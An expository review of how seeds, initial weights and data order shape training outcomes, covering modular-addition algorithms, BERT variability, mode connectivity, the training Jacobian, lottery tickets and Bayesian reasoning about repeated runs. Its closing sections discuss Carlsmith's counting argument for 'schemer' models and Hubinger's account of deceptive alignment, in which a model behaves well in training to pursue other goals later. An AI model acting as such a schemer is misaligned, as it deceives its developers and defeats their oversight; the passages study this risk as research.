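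Bürgin and colleagues also explain why some attempts to remove the ordering problem fail. Permanently fixing some of a network's weights can ensure that no two hidden units are interchangeable. Independent runs should then assign the same feature to the same unit and need no matching. In practice this works only sometimes, because on data with little variety, two units with different fixed weights can still compute the same features. Runs agree on the assignment only if the fixed weights let one unit compute a feature with much smaller weights than the others would need.

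The evidence from weights supports the idea of one optimum only in a loose sense. Some wide networks lie in the same low-loss region once their neurons are matched, but such a region can contain networks that compute many different functions. The experiments behind this claim typically compare two to ten networks per setting.

### Learned algorithms for modular addition

Two networks can give the same answer for every possible input and still compute it differently. Researchers test this on modular addition, in which a network learns to add two numbers and keep the remainder after division by n. With n = 59 there are only 3,481 possible inputs, so researchers can check that two networks agree on all of them.

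In *The Clock and the Pizza* (2023), Zhong and colleagues describe two algorithms that small transformers seem to learn. Both place each number a on a circle at the angle ka, where k is 2π/59 times a whole number called the frequency. The "clock" algorithm multiplies the coordinates of the two numbers to obtain the angle k(a + b), much like adding two hours on a clock face. Its score for a candidate answer c is

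cos(k(a + b − c)),

which is highest when c is correct. The "pizza" algorithm averages the two points instead of multiplying their coordinates. The average lies on the line through the centre at half the angle of the sum, and the network then doubles that angle. *Modular addition without black-boxes* (2024) gives the resulting score as

|cos(k(a − b)/2)| cos(k(a + b − c)).

The extra factor makes the score depend on the difference between the two numbers. With frequency 1, the factor is 0.999 for 14 + 15 but 0.027 for 0 + 29. This is because 0 and 29 lie almost opposite each other on the circle, so their average is close to its centre. With frequency 2, the factor for 0 + 29 rises to 0.999. A pizza network can therefore solve the whole task by combining several frequencies, whereas the clock score is equally strong for both sums at any frequency.

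Zhong and colleagues report that small changes in settings or initial weights can change which algorithm a network learns, and that some networks use several at once. But the clearest contrast in their work is between architectures. Transformers with ordinary attention learned the "clock" algorithm, while those with attention fixed at a constant value learned the "pizza" algorithm. This contrast does not show that training one architecture from different seeds produces different algorithms.

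Later papers dispute that the two algorithms are fundamentally different. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) argues that both are versions of the Chinese Remainder Theorem, which shows how to identify a number from several remainders. For example, 8 is the only number from 0 to 14 that leaves a remainder of 2 when divided by 3 and 3 when divided by 5. Because 59 is prime, a network can only approximate this. A unit with frequency 15 repeats its response every 59/15 = 3.93 steps, so if it responds strongly to one number, it also does so to numbers four away. A group of such units narrows the answer to roughly every fourth number, and groups with other frequencies rule out the remaining wrong answers. The paper finds this pattern in one of Zhong and colleagues' pizza networks and in a clock network.

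*On the geometry and topology of representations* (2025) re-examines the claim with four architectures, including both types of transformer, and argues that the two types learn equivalent representations. If so, both types learn the same algorithm, which has been described at two levels of detail.

The seed still affects which frequencies a network uses. With n = 59 there are 29 distinct frequencies, and multiplying every number by a suitable constant turns any one of them into any other. The task therefore gives no reason to prefer one, so which ones a network uses depends on chance. A network that uses three frequencies could use any of 3,654 sets. If we count each set as a separate solution, there are thousands, even though they all use the same algorithm.

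Chughtai, Chan and Nanda reached a similar conclusion in 2023 for a wider class of tasks. They trained small networks on group operations, such as modular addition and applying one shuffle after another. According to their analysis, the networks represent each element of the group by a matrix, so that multiplying two matrices corresponds to combining the elements. A group has several such representations. The networks all used this kind of algorithm, but which representations each network learned, and in what order, appeared arbitrary.

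In 2024, Stander and colleagues proposed a different algorithm for networks that learned to combine shuffles of five or six objects, based on subgroups of the shuffles instead of matrices. Two research groups can thus describe similar networks differently, so different published algorithms do not necessarily mean that the training runs reached different solutions.

### Internal structure in language models

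For larger models, researchers can compare only coarse features of the mechanism. One is when induction heads appear. These attention components find an earlier occurrence of the current word and predict that the word that followed it will come next. *Predicting the Emergence of Induction Heads in Language Model Pretraining* (2025) trained three seeds in each of six settings. In every setting, induction heads appeared at similar times across seeds. The typical variation between seeds was 2% to 16% of the number of training steps, while the time of appearance differed about 25-fold between settings.

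Another way to compare runs is to measure how similar each network's layers are to one another. *Logic Before Language* (2026) did this for every pair of layers in a language model, using three seeds, after training on 10 billion words or word fragments. The patterns of similarity from different seeds correlated at about 0.99, both in models trained only on language and in models trained first on formal symbols. This shows that the layers divide the work in a similar way across runs, but not that they contain the same features, because the measurement never compares a layer in one run with a layer in another.

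### Disagreement between image classifiers

Fort, Hu and Lakshminarayanan (2019), in *Deep Ensembles*, compared the predictions of image classifiers and found that networks trained from different random starts disagreed much more with each other than snapshots from a single run did. Networks sampled from the region around one trained network also gave similar predictions, even when their weights were far apart. Different random starts therefore lead to different functions, and sampling around one solution does not recover that variety.

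This finding is compatible with the work on matching, in which independent runs share a low-loss region, because one region can contain different functions, as the regression example shows. *Uncertainty quantification for trustworthy deep learning* (2026) describes Fort and colleagues' networks as separated by high-loss barriers, but these are barriers before matching.

Practitioners use this disagreement by averaging the predictions of several runs, often five. Some researchers interpret such an ensemble as an approximate sample from the posterior, but according to the same review, ordinary ensembles lack the formal justification of Bayesian sampling methods. Differences between runs do not show that training finds each function as often as volume-weighted sampling would.

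Training runs can disagree on individual images without some being better than others. In *On the Variance of Neural Network Training with respect to Test Sets*, Jordan argues that much of the variation in test accuracy between runs comes from the limited size of the test set. He estimates that repeated runs on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet would have nearly the same accuracy on an unlimited supply of new images from the same source.

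A calculation for two classes shows why. Suppose that 70% of runs label a certain kind of image "cat", and that 70% of these images really are cats. Jordan builds on earlier evidence that the proportions of votes do match the truth in this way. A random run is then wrong on such an image with probability

0.7 × 0.3 + 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.42.

For each image, the variance in whether a run is right is 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.21, exactly half the error rate. The same ratio holds for any proportion of votes. If a run's errors on different images are independent, its accuracy on n test images therefore has variance

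(error rate) / (2n).

With an error rate of 5% and 10,000 images, the standard deviation across runs is 0.16 percentage points. Two equally good networks will often differ by 0.2 points, so choosing the seed with the higher score gains almost nothing on new images.

This variation is harmless if only average accuracy on similar images matters. The runs still learn different functions, and two runs disagree 42% of the time on the ambiguous images above. Jordan's result also assumes that new images come from the same source as the test set.

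### Equal test scores, different rules

Runs with the same test accuracy can differ greatly on other kinds of input. In 2020, McCoy, Min and Linzen trained the language model BERT 100 times to judge whether one sentence follows from another. All runs started from the same pretrained weights and differed only in the initial weights of the small output layer and the order of the examples. All 100 scored between 83.6% and 84.8% on ordinary test sentences.

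The runs were then tested on HANS, a test set designed to expose a shortcut. In the training data, a sentence that reuses another sentence's words usually follows from it. But "The teacher thanked the pilot" does not imply "The pilot thanked the teacher". On pairs with the subject and object swapped, accuracy ranged from 0% to 66.2% across runs. Some runs had adopted the shortcut completely, and others had partly learned to use word order. The training data and the ordinary test set contain too few such pairs to distinguish the shortcut from a rule that uses word order.

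These differences can also appear in the geometry of the loss. In 2022, Juneja and colleagues fine-tuned language models on similar tasks and found that the runs formed clusters. Loss stayed low along straight lines between runs in the same cluster, but lines between clusters crossed a barrier. The clusters followed different rules on diagnostic tests. On one task, the networks in one cluster mostly ignored word order, while those in another relied on shortcuts based on sentence structure. All these runs shared their pretrained weights, so shuffled units are unlikely to explain the barriers. Here a barrier did indicate a difference in behaviour, although a low barrier between independent runs would not rule one out.

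D'Amour and colleagues (2020) call a training procedure underspecified if it can return many networks that score equally well on held-out data but behave differently in use. They found examples in image recognition, medical imaging and language. In one experiment, 50 ImageNet classifiers that differed only in their random seeds had almost identical accuracy on ordinary photographs, but their accuracy varied much more on pixelated ones.

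Jordan's findings are consistent with these results. He studied average accuracy on inputs like those in training, which the training data constrain tightly. McCoy et al. and D'Amour et al. chose inputs for which the training data do not determine the answer. Runs differ on such inputs, and test accuracy does not show which rule a run has learned.

### Seeds in language-model pretraining

Pretraining, the first and most expensive stage of building a language model, costs too much for most researchers to repeat many times. In 2025, van der Wal and colleagues released PolyPythias, a public collection of 45 new Pythia training runs, with nine added seeds for each of five model sizes from 14 million to 410 million parameters. *Do Deep Networks Forget Initialization?* (2026) summarises the outcome as broadly stable training with some identifiable outliers, and cites evidence that language models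 retain a detectable trace of their training seed.

Training runs grow more alike at some stages of training and less alike at others. Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel (2025), in *Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds*, measured the average Kullback–Leibler divergence between the next-word probabilities of models with different seeds. At first, every model gives all words nearly equal probability. The models then quickly become more alike, quickly move apart, and finally converge slowly. Larger models converge faster in this last phase, and the smaller ones never converge again. Models also converge sooner and more reliably on frequent words and function words such as "the" than on rare words and content words.

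An average over seeds can hide two distinct outcomes. In 2025, Rosie Zhao and colleagues trained small transformers with many seeds on tasks that require a model to handle longer sequences than it has seen. At some model sizes, the scores formed two peaks, one for runs that succeeded and one for runs that failed. If half the runs score 100% and half score 10%, the average is 55%, though no run scores close to that. The probability of success changed gradually with model size, but scores from single runs could jump from one size to the next, depending on the seeds, so what looks like a sudden new ability at a certain size may reflect a lucky seed.

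Several studies repeat pretraining at a larger scale, though with only three seeds. *The Lexical Imprint of Pre-training Data* (2026) reports that average benchmark scores for models with 1.3 and 3.3 billion parameters had standard deviations of 0.03 to 0.56 percentage points across training seeds. *Synthetic Pre-pretraining Survives Scale, but Not as a Grammatical Prior* (2026) tests whether training on artificial data before natural language improves a 3-billion-parameter model. In each category of practical tasks, the effect had the same sign in all three seeds. On a test of grammar, it ranged from −0.3 to +0.9 points across seeds, so a single run could have suggested that the artificial data helped or that it hurt.

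Fine-tuning can produce larger differences. *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026) repeated one fine-tuning recipe with different seeds and tested the resulting models on 1,000 fixed questions. The variation between runs was about twice the sampling error for a test of this size, which was ±3.4 percentage points. Jordan's explanation cannot account for this, because if a run's errors on different questions were independent, the spread between runs could not exceed the sampling error. Some runs must therefore have been better than others on many questions at once.

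The number of seeds limits what such studies can detect. If one run in ten ends with clearly different behaviour, a study with three runs will miss it 73% of the time, one with nine runs will miss it 39% of the time, and one with 100 runs will almost never miss it. Three similar pretraining runs are therefore good evidence about the typical outcome but very weak evidence that no other outcome exists.

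## Predicting a trained network from its initial weights

Predicting a trained network can mean predicting the distribution of endpoints over many runs, as volume-weighted sampling tries to do, or predicting where one particular run will end. In the three-layer diagonal network discussed earlier, about 30% of runs end near one solution and the rest near another. With only these percentages, the best strategy is to guess the more common solution every time, which is wrong for about 30% of runs. Comparing a run's initial weights almost always gives the right answer.

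On deterministic hardware, the seed determines the endpoint, and we can always find it by training the network. A forecast is useful only if it takes less computation than training and beats a simple baseline. For example, if 95% of runs fail, always predicting failure is right 95% of the time.

### When the data order stops mattering

Frankle, Dziugaite and colleagues (2019), in *Linear Mode Connectivity and the Lottery Ticket Hypothesis*, tested how early in training the weights determine which low-loss region a run will reach. Their experiment works as follows:

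1. Train a network for k steps.
2. Make two copies and train both to the end, with different data orders and different random alterations of the images.
3. Measure the error at 30 points on the straight line between the two final networks.
4. Subtract the average error of the two networks from the highest error on the line. If the result is below two percentage points, the network counts as stable at step k.

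When k is zero, the copies share only their random initial weights. A version of LeNet trained on MNIST was already stable at that point. For all the larger image tasks, the error on the line rose to the level of random guessing, so the initial weights alone did not determine even the region. Every network became stable later:

| Network | Dataset | Stable from | Share of training completed |
|---|---|---|---|
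| LeNet | MNIST | the start | 0% |
| VGG-16 | CIFAR-10 | step 1,000 | 1.5% |
| ResNet-20 | CIFAR-10 | step 2,000 | 3% |
| Inception-v3 | ImageNet | epoch 28 | 16% |
| ResNet-50 | ImageNet | epoch 18 | 20% |

These figures use test error. On the training images, ResNet-50 became stable later, and Inception-v3 did not become stable at any point they tested.

Copies made later also have less time to move apart, which could have produced the same pattern. To check this, Frankle and colleagues trained the copies of ResNet-20 and VGG-16 for a full-length run after the split, whatever the value of k, and the results did not change.

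Different training runs of a stable network can still end at different functions, because a region with no barriers can contain many of them. We also can't predict from the experiment which region a run will reach or how the network will behave there.

### Tiny changes at the start

In the branching experiment, the copies receive different batches for the rest of training. Kwok, Altıntaş and colleagues (2025), in *The Butterfly Effect*, instead trained copies on the same batches in the same order, on deterministic hardware, so that they differed only by one small change to the weights at a chosen step.

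For a ResNet-20 trained on CIFAR-10, changing the weights at the very start of training by about 0.01% of their initial size produced a large barrier between the final networks. Changing even a single weight had this effect. The same changes produced much lower barriers when made 0.5% of the way through training. By the halfway point, only changes of about 10% of the initial size produced any barrier.

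Reordering the hidden units did not reduce the barriers. The matching algorithm may have missed a better ordering, but in earlier work it had reduced barriers between networks with different initial weights. Kwok and colleagues therefore think the copies learned different functions. Copies with higher barriers between them also had less similar internal activity.

Wider and shallower networks, larger batches and a slower initial increase in the learning rate made training less sensitive, while Adam and weight decay made it more sensitive. Combining a wide, shallow network with a slower increase helped further but did not remove the barriers. Unlike in the simplest model of chaos, the distance between the copies did not grow exponentially during training.

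If changing one initial weight can send a run to a different region, a summary of those weights, such as their average size in each layer, cannot reliably predict which region the run will reach. It may still predict properties that the regions share, such as overall accuracy.

Pretrained networks are far less sensitive than randomly initialised ones, but more pretraining does not always reduce sensitivity further. Kwok and colleagues fine-tuned BERT models from checkpoints at 20,000, 200,000 and 2 million pretraining steps. On two of the five language tasks, the barriers were highest for the last checkpoint.

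### The training Jacobian

The training Jacobian measures this sensitivity in every direction at once. It is the matrix J of derivatives of the final weights with respect to the initial ones. For a small change δ to the initial weights,

w_end(w_start + δ) ≈ w_end(w_start) + Jδ.

In the earlier linear regression with x = (1, 2), J = I − xxᵀ/5. Training completely removes any change to the initial weights along (1, 2) but fully preserves a change along (2, −1), which is parallel to the line of solutions.

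Training can also amplify a change in the initial weights. In the three-layer diagonal network, when u₂ starts at 0.001, raising the initial u₁ from 0.001 to 0.003 moves its final value from nearly 0 to about 1.71, an increase roughly 850 times the initial change.

Belrose and Scherlis (2024), in *Understanding Gradient Descent through the Training Jacobian*, calculated J for a network with 4,810 weights that classified small images of digits. They used the singular values of J, which are the factors by which it stretches or shrinks changes along a set of perpendicular directions. There were three groups, with gradual boundaries between them:

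- **Amplified:** training magnified changes along about 500 directions, some of them by orders of magnitude.
- **Preserved:** along about 3,000 directions, changes kept almost exactly the same size and direction.
- **Contracted:** along about 750 directions, training partly cancelled the change.

Along one tested direction that training preserves, the linear formula stayed accurate even for changes of size 1,000. Along the most amplified direction, it failed for changes between 0.1 and 1. The final weights are therefore easy to predict in directions where training does almost nothing, and much harder where it amplifies differences.

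When Belrose and Scherlis moved the trained network's weights along the preserved directions, its predictions on test images barely changed. On images of random noise, such moves had about as much effect as moves in other directions, and they also changed its predictions on digits with inverted colours.

If a pixel is blank in every training image, the weights attached to it have a gradient of zero, so without weight decay they keep their random initial values. Two networks with different initial values can therefore differ on unusual images in which that pixel is not blank.

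The preserved directions depend mostly on the training images. They overlapped strongly between two random starts and between runs with correct and shuffled labels, but almost disappeared when the training images were random noise. Training restricted to the preserved directions made no progress, while training restricted to the remaining ones worked about as well as ordinary training.

Predicting an endpoint with the Jacobian takes a lot of computation, because calculating it means differentiating through the whole training run. The Jacobian also has one entry for every pair of initial and final weights, which is 23 million entries for this small network. It connects sensitivity to the earlier question of volume, because its determinant gives the factor by which training expands or compresses a small cluster of starting points.

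### Forecasts that need no training

For very wide networks, the tangent-kernel formula predicts the trained outputs from the initial outputs and gradients. It assumes these gradients stay nearly constant during training, so it fails when the network learns new features.

In the two-layer diagonal network discussed earlier, for example, the formula predicts the same final coefficients, (1, 2), for every initial scale. The prediction is accurate for large initial weights but not for small ones. When every weight starts at 0.01, the gradient with respect to u₂ is far from constant, because it is proportional to u₂, which grows about 160-fold during training.

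A kernel calculated after training has started may predict the trained network better than one calculated from the initial weights. Kwok and colleagues cite a 2020 finding by Fort and others that a linear kernel can approximate training once the early chaotic phase is over.

In some small models, the initial weights predict which feature each hidden unit will learn. In *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition*, He, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained a network with 512 hidden units to add two numbers modulo 23. Each unit has one incoming weight for each number from 0 to 22 and one outgoing weight for each possible answer. Each set of 23 weights can be written as a constant plus 11 waves of different frequencies. Every unit starts with a random mixture of all 11 frequencies and has essentially one left after training.

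He and colleagues analyse this competition for small initial weights and units that square their inputs. Early in training, each frequency in each unit then grows independently of the others. Its growth depends on the sizes of its incoming and outgoing waves and on their misalignment,

D = 2φ − ψ,

where φ is the phase of the incoming wave and ψ that of the outgoing one. The growth rate is proportional to cos D, so a frequency grows fastest when D is zero and initially shrinks when D is more than 90 degrees. Training also moves D towards zero. Since larger waves grow faster, a frequency that starts large and well aligned quickly outgrows the rest.

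The initial weights determine which frequency each unit learns. The forecast covers only this assignment of frequencies to units, not the function the network computes. All 11 frequencies appear among the 512 units, and the complete network adds correctly.

The same is true of the ReLU networks that Tsikouras and colleagues studied, where the initial weights predict how much each unit contributes to a linear target. The median error of these predictions was at most about 9% of a unit's share. The predictions require knowing the target's direction, which in that task is most of the answer.

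### Lottery tickets

Under the lottery ticket hypothesis, which Frankle and Carbin proposed in 2019, a randomly initialised network contains a much smaller subnetwork that could reach the same accuracy as the full network if trained alone. To find one, researchers train the full network, remove the smallest-magnitude weights, and reset the rest to their initial values. They may repeat this several times before training the final subnetwork.

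In Frankle and colleagues' experiments, a LeNet with 3.5% of its weights reached 98.2% accuracy on MNIST, compared with 98.3% for the full network. When they gave the same subnetwork new random initial weights, accuracy fell to 97.5%, so the original values helped slightly.

The method failed on a standard ResNet-20. With 16.8% of the weights left, accuracy was 3.2 percentage points below that of the full network, and no better than with randomly chosen or newly initialised weights. The method worked when Frankle and colleagues returned the weights to their values at step 500, less than 1% of the way through training, instead of their initial values. For a ResNet-50, they had to return the weights to their values after about five epochs.

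These subnetworks reached full accuracy only once they were stable in the branching experiment. Those that were stable at initialisation could train successfully from there, while the others needed some training first.

Lottery tickets show that some initial weights are more useful than others. They are weak evidence that anyone can forecast training from the initial weights, however, because finding the subnetwork requires training the full network first.

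### Separating initial weights from data order

The branching experiment shows that changing only the data order can send a network to a different region. To compare the effects of initial weights and data order directly, researchers have to vary each while holding the other fixed.

Dufour, Efros and Pérez (2026), in *The FID Lottery*, did this with image generators trained on ImageNet. They scored each network by its Fréchet Inception Distance (FID), which compares statistics of generated and real images; lower is better. Training these networks also adds fresh random noise to the images at every step, a third source of randomness. The average FID was 34.74 when all three sources varied.

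| What varied between runs | Standard deviation of FID |
|---|---|
| All three sources | 0.438 |
| Training noise | 0.336 |
| Initial weights | 0.294 |
| Data order | 0.221 |
| Only hardware rounding | 0.047 |

The initial weights mattered somewhat more than the data order, but neither dominated. As in the image-classification experiments described at the beginning, their separate variances added up to more than the total variance. Most data orders gave nearly the same score, but a few runs were noticeably bad.

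The last row comes from 24 runs that shared every intended random choice. Their final weights typically differed by 5–6% of their overall size, yet their scores varied less than a single network's scores do when it generates new images. If rounding errors had the same effect as a new seed, the scores should have varied far more. By this measure, the generators seem less sensitive to tiny changes than the ResNet-20 in Kwok and colleagues' experiments.

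The order of the training data and the initial weights can both have large effects on how a network handles unfamiliar kinds of input. *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?* (2025) compared three data orders with three sets of initial weights across many training settings. Neither factor changed accuracy on data like the training set. On other data, each often changed accuracy by at least 10%, and in the largest case by more than 90%. The effects of the two factors had similar distributions.

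In *Pretraining Representation Lottery Determines Fine-tuning Generalization*, Yang and Park (2026) tested whether good initial weights stay good when the data order changes. They pretrained 278 small transformers on statements about 5,175 cities, such as the distance between two of them. The text identified each city only by a code, so the networks had to learn the map from these statements.

They then fine-tuned the networks to calculate the angle between two lines, each joining a pair of cities. In the fine-tuning examples, all four cities were in the Americas or all four were elsewhere, while the test mixed the two groups. Although the networks' pretraining losses were within 5% of each other, their test accuracy ranged from 7% to 50%.

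Yang and Park took the initial weights and data orders from ten of these runs and trained a network with every combination. A run's original score did not predict how well its initial weights would perform with other data orders (correlation −0.12), or how well its data order would perform with other initial weights (0.02). Each of the two best new combinations scored higher than both of the original runs it came from.

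They interpret this as an interaction between initial weights and data order. But they trained each combination only once, and Kwok and colleagues' results suggest that almost any change may instead act like a new random draw. The pass rates are compatible with this second explanation, since 14 of the 90 new combinations (16%) passed the threshold for generalising to mixed groups, compared with 62 of the original 278 runs (22%). Repeating each combination with tiny changes to the weights would help distinguish the two explanations.

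The PolyPythias collection includes versions of the language model Pythia-160M that were meant to have different initial weights from the original but the same data order. *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* (2026) reports, based on the earliest checkpoints, that these versions have the same initial weights as the original as well as the same data order. Even so, by the end of training they were about as far from the original in weight space as models trained with a different data order. Studies that used them to isolate the effect of the initial weights therefore need rechecking.

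### Forecasts from checkpoints

Forecasts made after training begins can use measurements such as the loss as well as the initial weights. In Yang and Park's experiment, 15 of the 278 pretrained networks (5.4%) later reached an accuracy of at least 30% on the mixed groups. Only two of these 15 were among the 27 networks with the lowest pretraining loss, so selecting networks by that loss was little better than chance.

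A better predictor was how accurately a simple linear formula could recover the correct angle from a network's internal activity before fine-tuning. The 27 networks that scored highest on this test included seven of the 15 successful ones, a success rate of 26%, almost five times the base rate. The test missed the other eight. With so few successes, the comparison with pretraining loss is uncertain, with a 95% interval for the difference of −4 to +41 percentage points.

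The outcome was largely determined before pretraining ended. Yang and Park also fine-tuned 266 networks from the point where each first reached a particular loss, which took between 35% and 100% of the full pretraining run. The results correlated at 0.84 with those from the final checkpoints. This forecast is much more accurate but requires fine-tuning every checkpoint.

The pretrained weights also mattered more than the order of the fine-tuning data. In a random sample of 43 pretrained networks, each fine-tuned ten times, differences between the pretrained networks accounted for 74% of the variance in accuracy. This cannot be a general rule, because the 100 BERT runs described earlier started from the same pretrained weights but differed greatly in how they handled word order.

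Early scores can be a poor guide to final scores when runs differ only in their seeds. Dufour and colleagues followed image generators for 2 million steps and found that the ranking of seeds before about 1 million steps predicted the final ranking only weakly. The final differences were small, so modest changes late in training could reorder the runs.

Forecasting is easier when runs also differ in settings such as the learning rate, because some settings clearly fail within a few epochs. *Predicting Deep Neural Network Training Outcomes from Early Training Telemetry* (2026) uses measurements from the first few epochs to predict final accuracy, whether a run will finish in the better half of its group, and whether training will break down. Success on runs with different settings does not show that the same measurements can distinguish runs that differ only in their seed.

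It is also unclear how much a network's training history improves forecasts of its future learning when its current state is already known. *When does a network's training history predict its future learning* (2026) notes that researchers rarely compare forecasts based on history with well-calibrated forecasts based on the current state, especially on types of task new to the forecasting method.

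## What evidence would justify expecting one outcome

Past training runs are evidence about the next one, even when nobody can calculate where a run will end. Suppose nine runs with different seeds all give outcome X. How strongly this supports the hypothesis "training always gives X" depends on the alternative hypothesis.

By Bayes' rule, we update our odds on two hypotheses by multiplying them by the Bayes factor, which is the probability of the results under one hypothesis divided by their probability under the other. The probability that nine runs all give X is 1 if training always gives X, and (1/2)⁹ = 1/512 if each run is equally likely to give X or Y. If all nine runs do give X, the Bayes factor is therefore 512 in favour of "always X".

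A more realistic alternative is that each run gives X with some unknown probability p. If every value of p is equally likely beforehand, the probability of nine X's is

∫₀¹ p⁹ dp = 1/10,

and the results favour "always X" by only 10 to 1. They barely count against the hypothesis that 99% of runs give X:

| Alternative to "always X" | Bayes factor after 9 runs | Bayes factor after 100 runs |
|---|---|---|
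| X or Y with equal chance | 512 | 1.3 × 10³⁰ |
| X with unknown probability, all values equally likely | 10 | 101 |
| X in 99% of runs | 1.09 | 2.7 |

When the probability is unknown, the odds also depend on which values we thought likely before the runs. The Jeffreys prior, a common choice that puts more weight near 0 and 1, gives odds of 5.4 to 1 after nine runs instead of 10 to 1.

We can predict the next run without settling whether X is inevitable. Suppose nine runs have all given X. If all values of p, the probability that a run gives X, were equally likely beforehand, the probability that a tenth run also gives X is 10/11, or 91%. If we began with even odds between this hypothesis and "always X", it is 99.2%.

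Runs without an exception also limit how common exceptions could be. If a fraction q of runs are exceptions, the probability of seeing none in 100 runs is (1 − q)¹⁰⁰, which falls below 5% when q is above about 3%. So 100 runs without an exception give a 95% upper bound of about 3% on the exception rate. The bound is 28% after nine such runs and 63% after three. Lowering it to one in a million would take about three million such runs.

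### What the calculation assumes

The runs must be independent. If 100 fine-tuning runs from one pretrained network all give X, they limit the exception rate for that network to about 3%. But they count as only one observation of pretrained networks, so the exception rate across other pretrained networks could still be as high as 95%. The 100 BERT runs described earlier have this limitation.

The next run must also use the same architecture, data and procedure as the earlier runs. In the two-layer diagonal network, even if 100 runs from large initial weights all reached the same solution, that would not predict where a run from small ones ends. Developers of large models usually change the size, data or training method from one model to the next, so their earlier models are usually not repeats of the same run.

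Researchers must count every run, including those that failed or looked odd, and their test must distinguish X from Y. If the test recognises only one in five runs that end in Y, 100 results of "X" give an upper bound of about 15% on the rate of Y, compared with 3% if it recognised all of them. If the test never recognises Y, the results can't be used to estimate how often Y occurs.

### Inputs unlike the training data

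A test on inputs like the training data often can't distinguish the outcomes that matter. In *How likely is deceptive alignment?*, Hubinger (2022) uses an example from the researcher Ajeya Cotra in which a network learns to separate images of blue objects of one shape from images of red objects of another shape. It could sort them by colour or by shape. Both rules give the right answer on every training image, but they give opposite answers if we swap the colours. Hubinger reports that networks consistently learn to use colour.

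Both rules predict the same labels for new images with the original colours, so the Bayes factor between them is 1 however many runs we test. If a run follows one of the rules exactly, a single image with swapped colours would show which one it learned. Repeating this test across many runs could then show how often each rule appears.

Even this test covers only one kind of unfamiliar input. Two networks that both sort red and blue objects by colour might disagree about green ones. Before testing, researchers have to think of the ways networks that fit the training data could differ.

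Changing the training data can remove the ambiguity about which rule a model will learn. In a video game called CoinRun, researchers trained an agent on levels where the coin was always at the right-hand edge, and the agent learned to go right instead of seeking the coin. A commenter on Belrose and Pope's *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom* (2024) recalls that Langosco and colleagues fixed this by moving the coin in only a couple of percent of training episodes. The agent then learned to seek the coin, rather than some strange rule that handled those episodes and failed elsewhere. This is encouraging, though the researchers already knew which two rules they were trying to separate.

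### Grounds other than repetition

A mathematical proof can cover runs that nobody has carried out, but it no longer applies if the real run breaks an assumption that matters, such as a tiny learning rate, or stops before the result takes effect. For example, the maximum-margin theorem for logistic regression is correct, but a run of realistic length can stop well short of the maximum-margin direction. Researchers can test how well a proof applies in practice by relaxing its assumptions in experiments and checking whether the endpoint changes.

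A measured volume ratio supports a prediction only if training does not favour the other outcome by a larger factor. Training did favour the other outcome that strongly in the binary networks described earlier, where the optimiser found solutions much rarer than the typical ones. The prediction also fails if the measurement misses other regions with the same behaviour.

Scherlis and Belrose suggest that volume predicts the results of adaptive methods such as Adam less well than those of SGD. They compare these methods to natural gradient descent, which measures a step by how much it changes the network's outputs rather than its weights. Such a method would partly cancel the advantage of functions that many weight settings produce. They suggest this as a possible reason why adaptive methods often generalise worse than SGD, but have not tested it.

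Anyone who argues that training will favour the simpler solution needs to choose a measure of simplicity before the result is known. In the example with coloured objects, colour looks simpler than shape because a network can read it from a single pixel. If each image came with the number of corners as an extra input, shape would be just as easy to read. Belrose and Pope warn that the argument can also become circular. If "simple" means "short in a language that gives short descriptions to likely outcomes", calling an outcome simple only restates that it is likely. A simplicity argument fails if an equally reasonable measure reverses the ranking, or if the training setup weakens the bias towards simple solutions, as large initial weights did in tanh networks.

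If several optimisers all give X, the cause is probably something they share, such as the architecture or the data. But SGD, Adam and RMSprop also share their use of gradients and often their initialisation, so their agreement is weaker evidence that the architecture or data is responsible. Agreement with a search method that uses no gradients would be stronger evidence. If one optimiser reliably gave Y instead, that would show that the architecture and data alone do not determine the outcome.

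### Counting possible goals

AI alignment researchers, who study how to make AI systems do what their developers intend, have a long-running dispute about a prediction of this kind. The dispute concerns "schemers", models that perform well in training as a way of gaining power later. Carlsmith (2023), in *Scheming AIs*, sets out a counting argument for expecting them:

1. A model that is not a schemer needs a fairly specific goal to score well in training.
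2. A schemer can have almost any long-term goal, because scoring well now helps it pursue that goal later.
3. In this sense, there are more possible schemers that score well than non-schemers.
4. Other things equal, we should therefore expect SGD to produce a schemer.

Carlsmith told Belrose and Pope that he finds a "hazy" version of the counting argument more compelling. He reasons that there seem to be many ways for a model to be a schemer and still score well, so scheming deserves substantial weight unless we have some reason to think training avoids it. He admits that this argument is "not especially principled".

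He estimates a chance of about 25% that a model performs well in substantial part as a strategy for seeking power for itself or other AIs. The estimate applies to a model that consistently pursues goals, understands its own situation and is somewhat more capable than humans. Its developers must also have trained it with basic forms of pretraining and of reinforcement learning from human feedback, which rewards responses that people prefer, on varied real-world tasks that take a long time.

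In *Summing up "Scheming AIs" (Section 5)*, Carlsmith asks what grounds we would have for assuming that training had produced a non-schemer. He asks this after granting that advanced models will have goals and understand their situation, that many goals would lead to scheming, and that schemers would do nearly as well as possible in training. Someone who rejects any of these premises already has a reason to expect a non-schemer, without considering SGD.

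### Hubinger's two cases

Hubinger argues that training would favour scheming, which he calls deceptive alignment, whether path dependence is high or low. When it is high, similar training runs can take different routes to very different models, and when it is low, they converge on essentially the same simple solution. He treats these as two ends of a range and, in 2022, leaned slightly towards the low end.

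His evidence for high path dependence includes the BERT runs that behaved differently on unfamiliar sentences, and reinforcement learning, where the same setup can succeed in one run and fail in the next. For low path dependence, he cites grokking on arithmetic tasks and Mingard and colleagues' comparison of SGD with random weights.

The evidence for low path dependence is weaker than it may seem. If SGD finds each solution about as often as randomly sampling weights that fit the training data would, this supports convergence to one outcome only if that outcome fills nearly all the volume of such weights. Networks that learn modular addition exactly get every possible sum right, so there are no unfamiliar inputs on which their answers could differ.

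In both cases, Hubinger assumes that training is demanding enough that a model must fully understand the training objective to do well. He then compares three kinds of model:

- An internally aligned model has the intended goal built in.
- A corrigibly aligned model has a pointer to the intended goal, such as "do what this person wants". Hubinger compares it to a duckling that follows the first thing it sees.
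- A deceptively aligned model has some other long-term goal and behaves well in training so that it can pursue that goal later.

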